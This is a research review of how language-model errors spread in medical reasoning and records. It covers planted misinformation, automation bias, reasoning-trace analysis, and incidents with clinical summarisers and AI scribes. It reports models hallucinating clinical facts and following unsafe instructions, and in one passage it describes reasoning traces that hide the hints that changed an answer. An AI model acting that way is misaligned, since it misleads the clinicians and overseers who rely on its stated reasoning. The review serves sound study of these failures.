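Changing the wording of the prompt is a cleaner test because the false statement stays the same. In this study, a senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance of the statement by only three percentage points, while an appeal to popularity lowered it by almost twenty, perhaps because models have learned to associate such phrases with bad arguments.

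GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google, accepted about 64%. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well accept fewer.

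The prompt told the models to look for errors, much as Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about its own false claims. In ordinary use, a doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note doesn't ask whether the note is correct, so more errors could go unnoticed than the 46% suggests. On the other hand, the researchers allowed only yes or no answers, and a model that writes freely could express doubt.

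The other is the kind of error. Both Mount Sinai experiments test errors that a model with enough medical knowledge can recognise, such as the claim that cold milk treats a bleeding oesophagus or a mention of serum neurostatin, which doesn't exist. These are easier to catch than a false statement that a particular patient has had atrial fibrillation, which a model can't detect from medical knowledge alone.

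### From accepting a falsehood to acting on it

The false statement in the 2026 study was itself a recommendation, so accepting it comes close to acting on it. But the models did not have to draw any further conclusions from it, and the *Lancet* commentary notes that the researchers did not study effects on health outcomes.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) offers a way to separate harmless elaborations from dangerous ones. Allaf and Ozcan gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They sorted the responses by whether the consequences would be clinical, operational or epistemic (affecting what the reader believes), because an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. The same grading could show how many of the elaborations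 in the 2025 experiment would have changed a patient's care.

A third Mount Sinai study, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, did make models choose between actions. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that 20 models with openly available parameters received 601 cases with an unsafe instruction. They chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time, and 10.1% when the prompt included a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else. These figures are much lower than 66% or 46%, but the task was different. A model may follow an instruction that it can identify as unsafe, in which case the harm comes from deference rather than a false premise.

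To measure a full cascade, researchers would have to give models the same record with and without the false history and count how many recommendations change. Choi and colleagues came close to this when they replaced a correct impression with an unrelated diagnosis, which lowered o3-mini's F1 score by only 0.02. If false entries in records have a similarly small effect, models repeat and elaborate on far more falsehoods than they act on. However, the result comes from one model and 75 cases, and the rest of each case contradicted the planted diagnosis.

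### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Doctors who read a model's output are supposed to catch its errors, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, makes them less likely to do so. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a doctor who has read "no history of atrial fibrillation" prescribes apixaban anyway. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to, as when a model's summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't look for one.

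*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

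| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones and has no figures for readers working alone. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column, so the harm relative to working alone is smaller than the difference between the columns.

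*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, that did include a baseline. It reports that diagnostic accuracy fell significantly below that baseline when the AI advice was wrong, and that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. Taken literally, this would require an unaided accuracy of 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds. Ten times the odds would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 91%.

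Those two studies may reveal little about language models, which give advice in fluent prose rather than as a number on a scale. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a model improved the performance of less experienced physicians, but biased responses greatly reduced the gain, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it.

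*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to verify. This is relevant to error cascades like the apixaban trace, where the score and the dose are quick to check and only the false history requires going back to the record.

### Whether a written explanation helps the reader catch the error

A doctor who can see a model's reasoning might spot the bad step, but a detailed explanation might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their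 diagnoses in their own words and had no time limit.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to work alone and the rest to receive output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Of those who received it, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and 23 saw a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis. They left GPT-4's own errors in the output and planted none.

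The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with radiologists who worked alone, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data). The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or as the first item on its list. Where there are two numbers, the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was correct.

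| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step explanations gave a clear improvement. They also outperformed the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to readers being able to follow the reasoning and recognise when it is flawed.

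The last column supports that explanation only in part. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with a step-by-step explanation than with a list, but they followed them just as rarely with hardly any explanation. If reading the steps helped them catch errors, the step-by-step group should have followed wrong diagnoses less often than the group that had few steps to read. Its advantage over that group seems to come instead from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists being more willing to accept its right answers. The advantage persisted when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, so the model's higher accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

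Radiologists followed a right diagnosis 94% of the time when its step-by-step explanation contained an error, slightly more often than when the explanation was correct. They apparently judged the conclusion more than the steps.

The comparison between formats rests on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in five when it gave a single diagnosis, and in seven when it gave a list and only the first diagnosis counted. The errors were not all in the same cases, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. In three of the seven list errors, the right diagnosis was second, so the first may have been nearly right.

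Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists followed the model, but not how often they were right when the model was wrong, and a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one. For the step-by-step group, an upper limit on accuracy in these cases can be calculated from their other figures. They state that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so this group's overall accuracy was below 80%. In the 16 cases where the model was right, at least 90.8% of the radiologists agreed with it, which adds at least 0.8 × 90.8 = 72.6 percentage points to the group's overall accuracy. That leaves fewer than 7.4 points for the other fifth of the cases, or an accuracy below about 37% in those cases. Since 70% of the answers in these cases rejected the model's diagnosis, at least nearly half of those rejections must have led to a different wrong diagnosis.

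We can't tell whether GPT-4 made the radiologists worse in these four cases without knowing how the people who worked alone did on them. They may have done badly too, because cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for everyone. Spitzer and colleagues have published their data, so others could check this.

The timing of advice may matter as much as its format. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with general practitioners in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, and hardly at all if they came later. Wrong suggestions presumably also have the most influence before that point. If so, a doctor who consults a model first would risk anchoring on its errors, but waiting until the end would mean gaining little from its correct suggestions.

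### How help on average can coexist with harm

The experiments with wrong advice don't measure the overall effect of using a model. If its advice is mostly right in practice, doctors who use it may make more mistakes when it errs and still make fewer overall. The best evidence for this comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of general cardiologists working with and without AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They noticed most hallucinations, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors overall than those without it. AMIE corrected itself when asked about a hallucination, but a cardiologist had to notice the error first.

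*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes two earlier trials with GPT-4 that found less improvement. In the first, access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well alone. The second, on decisions about patient care, found a modest improvement.

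The effect on average depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, G the gain in the doctor's accuracy in those cases, and L the loss in the cases where the model is wrong. Then

change in average accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

A rough estimate of G comes from the radiology experiment, in which Spitzer and colleagues separately analyzed cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists working alone were right 78% of the time, and those with the model's help were right 90% to 96% of the time. These high figures suggest the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so G was somewhere between 12 and 18 percentage points.

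In this example, doctors' accuracy rises by 14 points (G) when the model is right and, purely as an assumption, falls by 20 points (L), from 50% to 30%, when it is wrong. If the model is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, 112 more of those 800 get a correct diagnosis, while 40 fewer of the other 200 do. Average accuracy rises by 7.2 points. A trial that reports only this average would correctly show that the model helps overall, but it would not show the 40 additional misdiagnoses. With these values, the model raises average accuracy as long as it is right in more than about 59% of cases.

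A better model makes fewer errors, but doctors may trust it more and so be misled more often when it is wrong. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and doctors trust it so much that their accuracy falls from 50% to 10% when it errs. Each wrong answer now causes twice as many additional misdiagnoses on average, but only 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, so additional misdiagnoses drop from 40 to 20. Growing trust is therefore not a reason to prefer a worse model, though it does make the remaining errors harder to notice, because the doctor is the only person who could catch them and has less reason to check.

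An average can also hide losses in particular clinics or among particular doctors. If a model errs mostly on unusual presentations, as LeCun's remark about rare questions suggests, a clinic that sees many such patients could fall below the 59% even if the hospital as a whole is far above it. G is also close to zero for some doctors. In the study of rare blood diseases, specialists did not improve with the model's suggestions, and a doctor who gains nothing when the model is right is worse off on average if its errors cause any loss at all.

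## Physicians' reviews of failed reasoning

When a model gives a wrong diagnosis, a physician can look for the cause, which an accuracy score doesn't show, by checking each step of the reasoning trace against the patient's record and medical knowledge. The physician marks the first statement that is false or doesn't follow from earlier ones and classifies the error, for instance as a misread record or a diagnosis settled on too early. The physician then reads the remaining steps to see whether the model built on the error, ignored it or corrected it.

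Two models that each get 60% of cases right may need different fixes. If one misreads scans and the other reads them correctly but ignores later test results, better training on images will help only the first. Physicians who review the reasoning can also find correct diagnoses that rest on false evidence, which an accuracy score counts as successes.

Few studies follow this procedure from start to finish. Kim and colleagues had physicians read what models wrote about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models put the events of a case in order, interpreted laboratory results and listed possible diagnoses. The physicians highlighted each hallucination, chose its type from a list and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). In one example, a model wrongly included an "irregular pulse" among a patient's findings in the emergency department. An irregular pulse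 is a common sign of atrial fibrillation, so later steps could have relied on this error, much as the apixaban trace relied on a false history. The physicians' labels record each error's type and risk, but not whether any later step used it.

### From two drugs to Kaposi sarcoma

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up and a final round with genetic results. The model has to request each piece of information separately before it commits to a diagnosis and treatment. A mistaken first idea can therefore affect which test results the model sees, unlike in ASCENT.

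In one case, a model assumed that a patient had HIV because of two drugs the patient had been prescribed. It then settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often appears as patches on the skin and is far more common in people with HIV. It kept to this diagnosis and missed the real one, a lymphoma that had returned.

The drugs were real, but inferring HIV from them was a guess, because doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. In Mukherjee and colleagues' terms, this guess is the native error. The next step is an accumulation error because it was reasonable for a patient with HIV. Anchoring then kept the model from revising the diagnosis. An accuracy score would record only a missed lymphoma, which might suggest that the model lacks knowledge of lymphoma. The trace shows that the error began earlier, so the remedy may be to confirm the patient's HIV status before relying on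 it.

Braitsch and colleagues evaluated 1,008 traces from the 17 models that provided full traces, one for each model, case and round. They report reasoning errors in 89 of them (8.8%). The most common were anchoring, premature closure and *search satisficing*, which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Hallucinated information was rare, so the case above is unusual in starting with a hallucination, though it continued in a typical way. Of the 93 errors in these traces, 27 were low severity, 56 medium and 10 high, and none was critical. The share of traces with an error ranged from 1.7% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

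However, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than physicians, marked these errors, and one of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 traces. At a rate of 8.8%, the sample would contain only four or five traces with errors, too few to test how well the model recognises each type. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own traces and those of four other Claude models.

The low error rate also contrasts with the models' diagnostic accuracy. On a rubric for clinical reasoning, 91% of the traces scored at least 6 out of 10, a threshold for high quality. Yet across all 32 models, the diagnosis was fully correct in only 49% of cases in the first round and 42% in the last. Some of this gap comes from strict marking, because many later diagnoses named the right disease but not its exact subtype. About a third of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were fully correct by the last.

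Much of the rest probably comes from information that the models never requested. They obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results. Models that requested more of the available information were also more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). A reviewer who checks the trace only for false statements will miss this failure, because a model can omit a test without saying anything false. Braitsch and colleagues measured incomplete work-ups separately and did not include them in their list of reasoning errors.

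### A parasite that was not in the scan

Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, used real patients. They turned 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images into conversations in which the findings arrive over several turns, and tested 15 models. GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning did best, with a fully correct diagnosis in 34% of cases. The researchers then examined failed diagnoses and described five types of failure, each with an example:

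| Type of failure | The patient's condition | The model's diagnosis | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | Organising pneumonia, an inflammation of the lung, related to smoking | Lung cancer | The model relied on early signs of cancer and overlooked the shrinking lesion and the biopsy |
| Knowledge mapping | Tick-borne encephalitis, a viral brain infection | Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, an immune disorder | It recognised the key findings but linked them to the wrong disease |
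| Perception | Chilaiditi syndrome, in which the bowel lies between liver and diaphragm | A gallbladder infection that produces gas | It mistook gas in the bowel for gas in the gallbladder |
| Premature closure | Onychomatricoma, a benign nail tumour | Melanoma under the nail | It kept its first idea despite later evidence for a benign tumour |
| Visual hallucination | Cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels, with bleeding in the brain | Neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain | It described signs that were not in the images |

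In the cavernoma case, the model reported cysts, an off-centre *scolex* (the head of a tapeworm larva) and a "dot sign". These are textbook signs of neurocysticercosis, in which the larva's head can appear on a scan as a dot inside a cyst. The diagnosis would have been reasonable if these signs had been present, but the reported findings were not grounded in the images. A doctor would have had little reason to object after reading only the model's text, but could have seen from the scan that the cysts were missing.

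In the lung case, the early evidence did suggest cancer, and in the nail case, melanoma was the model's first hypothesis rather than an invented finding. In both cases, the model failed to revise its view when new results arrived. A check for invented facts could have caught the tapeworm but probably not these two errors. The five examples show that such failures occur, but one example of each can't show how common they are.

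### Measuring how much one step matters

Marking an error doesn't establish how much it harmed the rest of the chain. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, tried to measure the contribution of every step. They had the model Qwen3-32B write several reasoning chains for each of several thousand medical questions, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, score them. The scores are combined into

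S = 0.3 × coherence + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × step quality + 0.1 × completeness + 0.1 × traceability + 0.1 × match with the correct answer − 0.6 × hallucination − 0.4 × invalid steps

V = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × S))

where V, the *trajectory value*, lies between 0 and 1. To find the value of a step, the researchers looked for two chains that begin with the same steps, one of which then adds another. The added step is worth the difference in V. If steps a, b and c have a V of 0.88 and steps a, b, c and d have a V of 0.95, then step d is worth +0.07.

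They then sorted the steps by this difference and by whether the chain's final answer matched the correct one:

| Label | Change in V | Final answer | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key driver | +0.05 or more | Right | 15.3% |
| Effective | Between −0.02 and +0.05 | Right | 58.9% |
| Detrimental | Below −0.02 | Right or wrong | 18.5% |
| Hallucinatory | +0.05 or more | Wrong | 7.3% together with invalid steps |
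| Invalid | Between −0.02 and +0.05 | Wrong | 7.3% together with hallucinatory steps |

The second step stood out, as 47% of second steps were key drivers and 22% were hallucinatory. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this step either puts the reasoning on the right course or introduces a deviation that spreads through the rest of the chain.

The label "hallucinatory" is misleading because nobody checked whether those steps were false. A step gets the label if it raises V in a chain that ends with a wrong answer, even if every statement in the step is true. A false step can count as a key driver if its chain ends with a right answer. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often the second step contained a hallucination.

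The formula also makes early steps more likely to count as key drivers. If an early step raises S from 0.2 to 0.3, V rises from 0.88 to 0.95, and the step can count as a key driver. An equal improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 raises V only to 0.98, so that step would count only as effective. Once V is above 0.95, no later step can be a key driver. In the analysis of chain length, V averaged 0.94 to 0.95 over the first four steps, which left little room for improvement. A second step also turns a single statement into a chain, which may raise the scores for coherence and completeness whatever the step contains.

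Zhu and colleagues also added errors to correct chains. Inserting steps from a different question, or replacing original steps with them, lowered V by 27% to 51%. Multiplying numbers by 2 to 10, or deleting important steps, lowered it by only 4% to 7%. They conclude that disorder in the chain does more damage than single factual errors. But the larger drops came from steps that belonged to a different question, so these results are better evidence about irrelevant content than about the order of steps.

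No model continued the reasoning after the researchers planted an error. If they multiplied a number in step 2, steps 3 and 4 stayed as they were. The experiment therefore measured how much the errors lowered the judge's score, not how far they spread. As a test of the judge, the result is worrying, because false numbers lowered the score only slightly. The missing "no" in the apixaban case is also a small change in an otherwise coherent text, and a judge that gives coherence the most weight might hardly penalise it.

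The same limit applies to a result that seems to contradict error cascades. V was lower when the wrong steps came at the end of a chain (0.477) than when they came at the beginning (0.540). But in the chains with early errors, the researchers had placed a complete, correct chain after the wrong steps, whereas a real model would have had to recover by itself.

Zhu and colleagues call 12.4% of the chains "coherent but wrong", and these most resemble an error cascade. Their average V was 0.94, close to the best group's 0.999, but their answers were mostly wrong and their hallucination score was 0.43, compared with 0.03 for the best group.

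Three specialists in geriatric medicine rated 300 of the chains without knowing their scores. Two specialists' rankings agreed moderately with V on evidence, traceability and professionalism, while the third's agreed less. Agreement was lower on hallucination. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are harder to judge because the reader has to find a specific factual error rather than form an overall impression. If so, the physicians' ratings are probably least reliable for hallucinations, the type of error that starts a cascade.

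### Fewer hallucinations when models write out their steps

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models and found that step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons, even though each written step can pass on an error. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on yes-or-no questions. Error cascades can still make a model fail, but because step-by-step reasoning prevents many other errors, they are not a good argument for making models answer immediately.

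Physicians in the study by Kim and colleagues blamed faulty reasoning about causes or timing, rather than gaps in knowledge, for 64% to 72% of the hallucinations that remained when models reasoned in steps. This doesn't mean that reasoning in steps produced those errors, because reasoning errors can make up a larger share of hallucinations even as their number falls. Suppose that models make 100 hallucinations without written steps, 60 from missing knowledge and 40 from faulty reasoning, and that writing out the steps prevents 45 of the knowledge errors and 10 of the reasoning errors. Faulty reasoning then accounts for 30 of the remaining 45, or 67%.

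The share also depends on the tasks. One of the three tasks the physicians reviewed was putting clinical events in order, which gives a model many chances to make mistakes about time. A causal mistake is not necessarily an error cascade, because it can occur in the last step and affect nothing else.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so the number of answers probably differed between questions. The survey didn't measure how often a model's answer contains a hallucination or how often one reaches a patient.

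For images, the benefit of longer reasoning is less certain. Yang, Xuan and colleagues compared ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL in three sizes. The thinking versions had hallucination rates 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points higher and were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5, by contrast, gave fully correct diagnoses in 34% of cases with medium reasoning and 27% with minimal reasoning. The hallucination rates may overstate the errors of models that consider more possibilities, since Yang, Xuan and colleagues counted any statement that the reference reasoning didn't support, including true ones. But the result agrees with what Fang and colleagues found for incomplete or misleading images.

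### From the first visible error to its cause

Reviewers usually know the correct diagnosis, which can make an early mistake look more obvious than it was. In the lung case, the first images and cell samples did suggest cancer, so suspecting it was reasonable. A reviewer who knows that the patient had pneumonia might mark that suspicion as the first error. The clearer mistake came later, when the model disregarded the shrinking lesion. Braitsch and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having each step judged only on what the model knew at the time.

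It also helps to review successful cases, because premature closure could be just as common in traces that end with the right diagnosis, where an early guess happened to be correct. Reviewers who read only failed traces and find premature closure in half of them might blame it for the failures.

Even a correctly marked first error may not have caused the wrong answer. In the cavernoma case, all the invented signs point to the same disease, which would be very unlikely if the model had misread the images at random. The model may have favoured neurocysticercosis from the start and then described signs that would support it. The invented signs would then be a result of the wrong diagnosis, although a reader would take them for its cause. GPT-4 similarly denied that 9677 was prime and then invented a factor.

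Researchers could test whether the error depended on the invented signs by deleting them and letting the model continue. If it still diagnosed a tapeworm infection, the signs were not necessary for the error. In the ClinHallu experiments, correcting the image descriptions turned many wrong answers into right ones, which suggests that the written description often affects the answer. Programs that automatically locate the first error need the same kind of test, because they also work from the written text.

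The trace can also omit what determined the answer, because it is text the model generates, not a record of the network's calculations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A reviewer of the other traces would have read an argument for the answer without learning that the hint had influenced it. In medicine, a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter could act as a similar hint.

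A model can also write a step and then not use it, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did with many of its wrong corrections in Feng and colleagues' training experiment. A reviewer who marked those corrections would have found errors that often had no effect on the result.

Braitsch and colleagues likewise warn that a well-written trace can accompany a wrong conclusion and make clinicians trust it too much. In their test, the model GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but only 56% for overall accuracy, about the average of all models. This alone doesn't show that its traces misrepresented its computation, since a model can draw a wrong conclusion from too few test results and still produce an accurate trace. Nobody could examine this question for 15 of the 32 models, because nine provided no reasoning and six, from the GPT-5 and Gemini series, provided only summaries. The first error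 visible in a summary may not be the first one the model made.

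## Cases from hospitals and courts

In experiments, researchers decide what the error is and who sees it. Cases from practice can show whether an early error also spreads when nobody has planted it, and what doctors, clerks and judges do with it. In these cases the error passes through several people and computer systems, and a language model writes only some of the text along the way.

### A diabetes diagnosis in London

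In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited by letter to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes in the UK, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed his medical records for *Fortune* magazine and reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the diabetes diagnosis came from a summary marked "generated by Annie AI".

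Annie, a tool from Anima Health, summarises documents arriving at a doctor's practice and suggests codes for the patient's record. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the time of the summary, but the summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It recorded chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the year before, with a list of medications and doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

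| Link in the chain | Who or what produced it | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| A summary with invented angina, diabetes and medications | The model | Nolan reviewed the record |
| A staff member noticed the mistake and began a corrected version, but saved the original | A person, after a distraction | Statement by Dr Matthew Noble for the National Health Service (NHS) |
| An invitation to diabetic eye screening | Routine administration | Nolan presumes that it came from the false entry |
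| A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test and went through the record with the patient | Two people | The patient's account |

The invitation, like the apixaban prescription, followed logically from a false premise. The invented angina could have led to more dangerous treatment, but Nolan reports no consequences from it.

The staff member found the error, but the correction never reached the record. The invitation letter gave the patient a reason to doubt the entry, and the nurse could check it by asking him. His first guess was that the letter was a clerical mistake. If he had not already had a blood test booked, he might have dismissed it, and the false diagnoses might have stayed in his record.

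Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error" and said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before filing. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the summaries are completely inaccurate. Both can be right, because the man would probably not have received the letter if the draft had been accurate or if a person had saved the correct version.

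Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. In June 2025, before Nolan's report appeared, Anima Health (2025) said that its transcription product was a registered Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class in the UK, and that it was seeking the stricter Class 2a registration. Nolan reports that Annie had the same Class 1 status. Tools in this class rely on a clinician to review the output before anyone acts on it or files it, and that safeguard failed in this case.

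Nobody has explained publicly why the model wrote this summary. "Health Hospital" in "Health City" looks like placeholder text from a sample letter. The model may have received little or no readable text and written a typical hospital letter instead, which would explain why nothing in the summary matched the visit. It may have added the medications because it had already invented the diabetes, or it may have invented everything together. Finding out would require the model's input and output, and its reasoning trace if it wrote one. The case is therefore good evidence that a model's error can spread through an institution, but weak evidence about how errors spread within a model's reasoning.

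### A tool that summarises hospital records

A single case also can't show how often such tools produce false statements. To measure that, researchers need to check many summaries, including those nobody has complained about. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues did this for Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital group. The tool had written 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters.

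The researchers built an automatic detector that splits each summary into small factual claims and flags the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five more, and then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, so they disagreed on about nine. That is a lot compared with the roughly 35 hallucinations expected among those claims at a rate of 11.79%. If the detector disagrees with physicians equally often in the other summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8.7%, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to about 14.8%, if every disagreement is a missed hallucination. Five summaries are also too few to show whether the detector works equally well for all kinds of patients.

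Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. "Fabricated" may be too strong, since a summary can also misstate a real test result or give it the wrong date. The number of false claims doesn't show how many mattered.

Yesil Science mentions no downstream effect. The figures show how often an error could have spread, but not whether a doctor copied it into a note, changed a treatment because of it or noticed it in time. In a survey, which gives only a hint of the answer, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

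When the tool generated a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A false statement in the first version might therefore be missing from the second. But if a doctor has already copied the first version into a note, later readers can't tell from the note that the tool might have written something else.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. It may have missed a smaller share of the information than of the notes, because notes from a long hospital stay often repeat each other. But if the tool doesn't read the one note that rules out a diagnosis, the model can't correct an earlier note that mentions the diagnosis as a possibility.

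### Notes written by AI scribes

*AI scribes* listen to a consultation, in which people hesitate and change their minds, and write a clinical note that should record what was decided. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Fox, Markham and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint) for a sore wrist, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the spica.

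Scribes and similar tools have also missed negatives, as the model did with the word "no" in the apixaban case. Healthwatch England, which represents NHS patients, collected reports of errors in AI-written records. According to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, one report concerned an MRI scan that showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. The AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. Other tools confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions.

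AI scribes also invented details in tests reviewed by the auditor general of Ontario, Canada. The tests covered 20 scribes that the provincial government had approved for purchase, and each scribe took notes on two simulated consultations. Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes* (2026) reports that nine scribes hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. Some notes included referrals for blood tests or therapy that nobody had made. A later clinician might wait for the test results or assume that the patient was already receiving help.

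There is less evidence on what happens to an error after it enters a note. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter, which other clinicians might read. But a scribe can write letters as well as notes, so the case doesn't establish that anyone copied the claim from one document to another.

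*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, and counted how many of those mistakes reached the clinical note.

| Interpreter's errors | Carried into the note by scribe A | By scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Words left out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Words replaced | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
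| Words added | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Errors in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one omission, the interpreter left out the patient's statement that they did not hear well. The last two rows suggest when a scribe can avoid repeating such an error. If an interpreter mistranslates the clinician, the scribe probably still hears the clinician's original words in the language of the note, but if the interpreter mistranslates the patient, the scribe may have only the translation to work from. The percentages are rough because they come from 20 errors in simulated visits, but for both scribes the difference between errors in patients' words and errors in clinicians' words is large.

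The clinician who signs the note is supposed to catch the scribe's errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot covering 100 general medicine admissions at a New York hospital group. Resident physicians changed a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, although the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Light editing is therefore a poor sign of quality. It may mean that the draft reads well, which is also why automation bias is a concern here.

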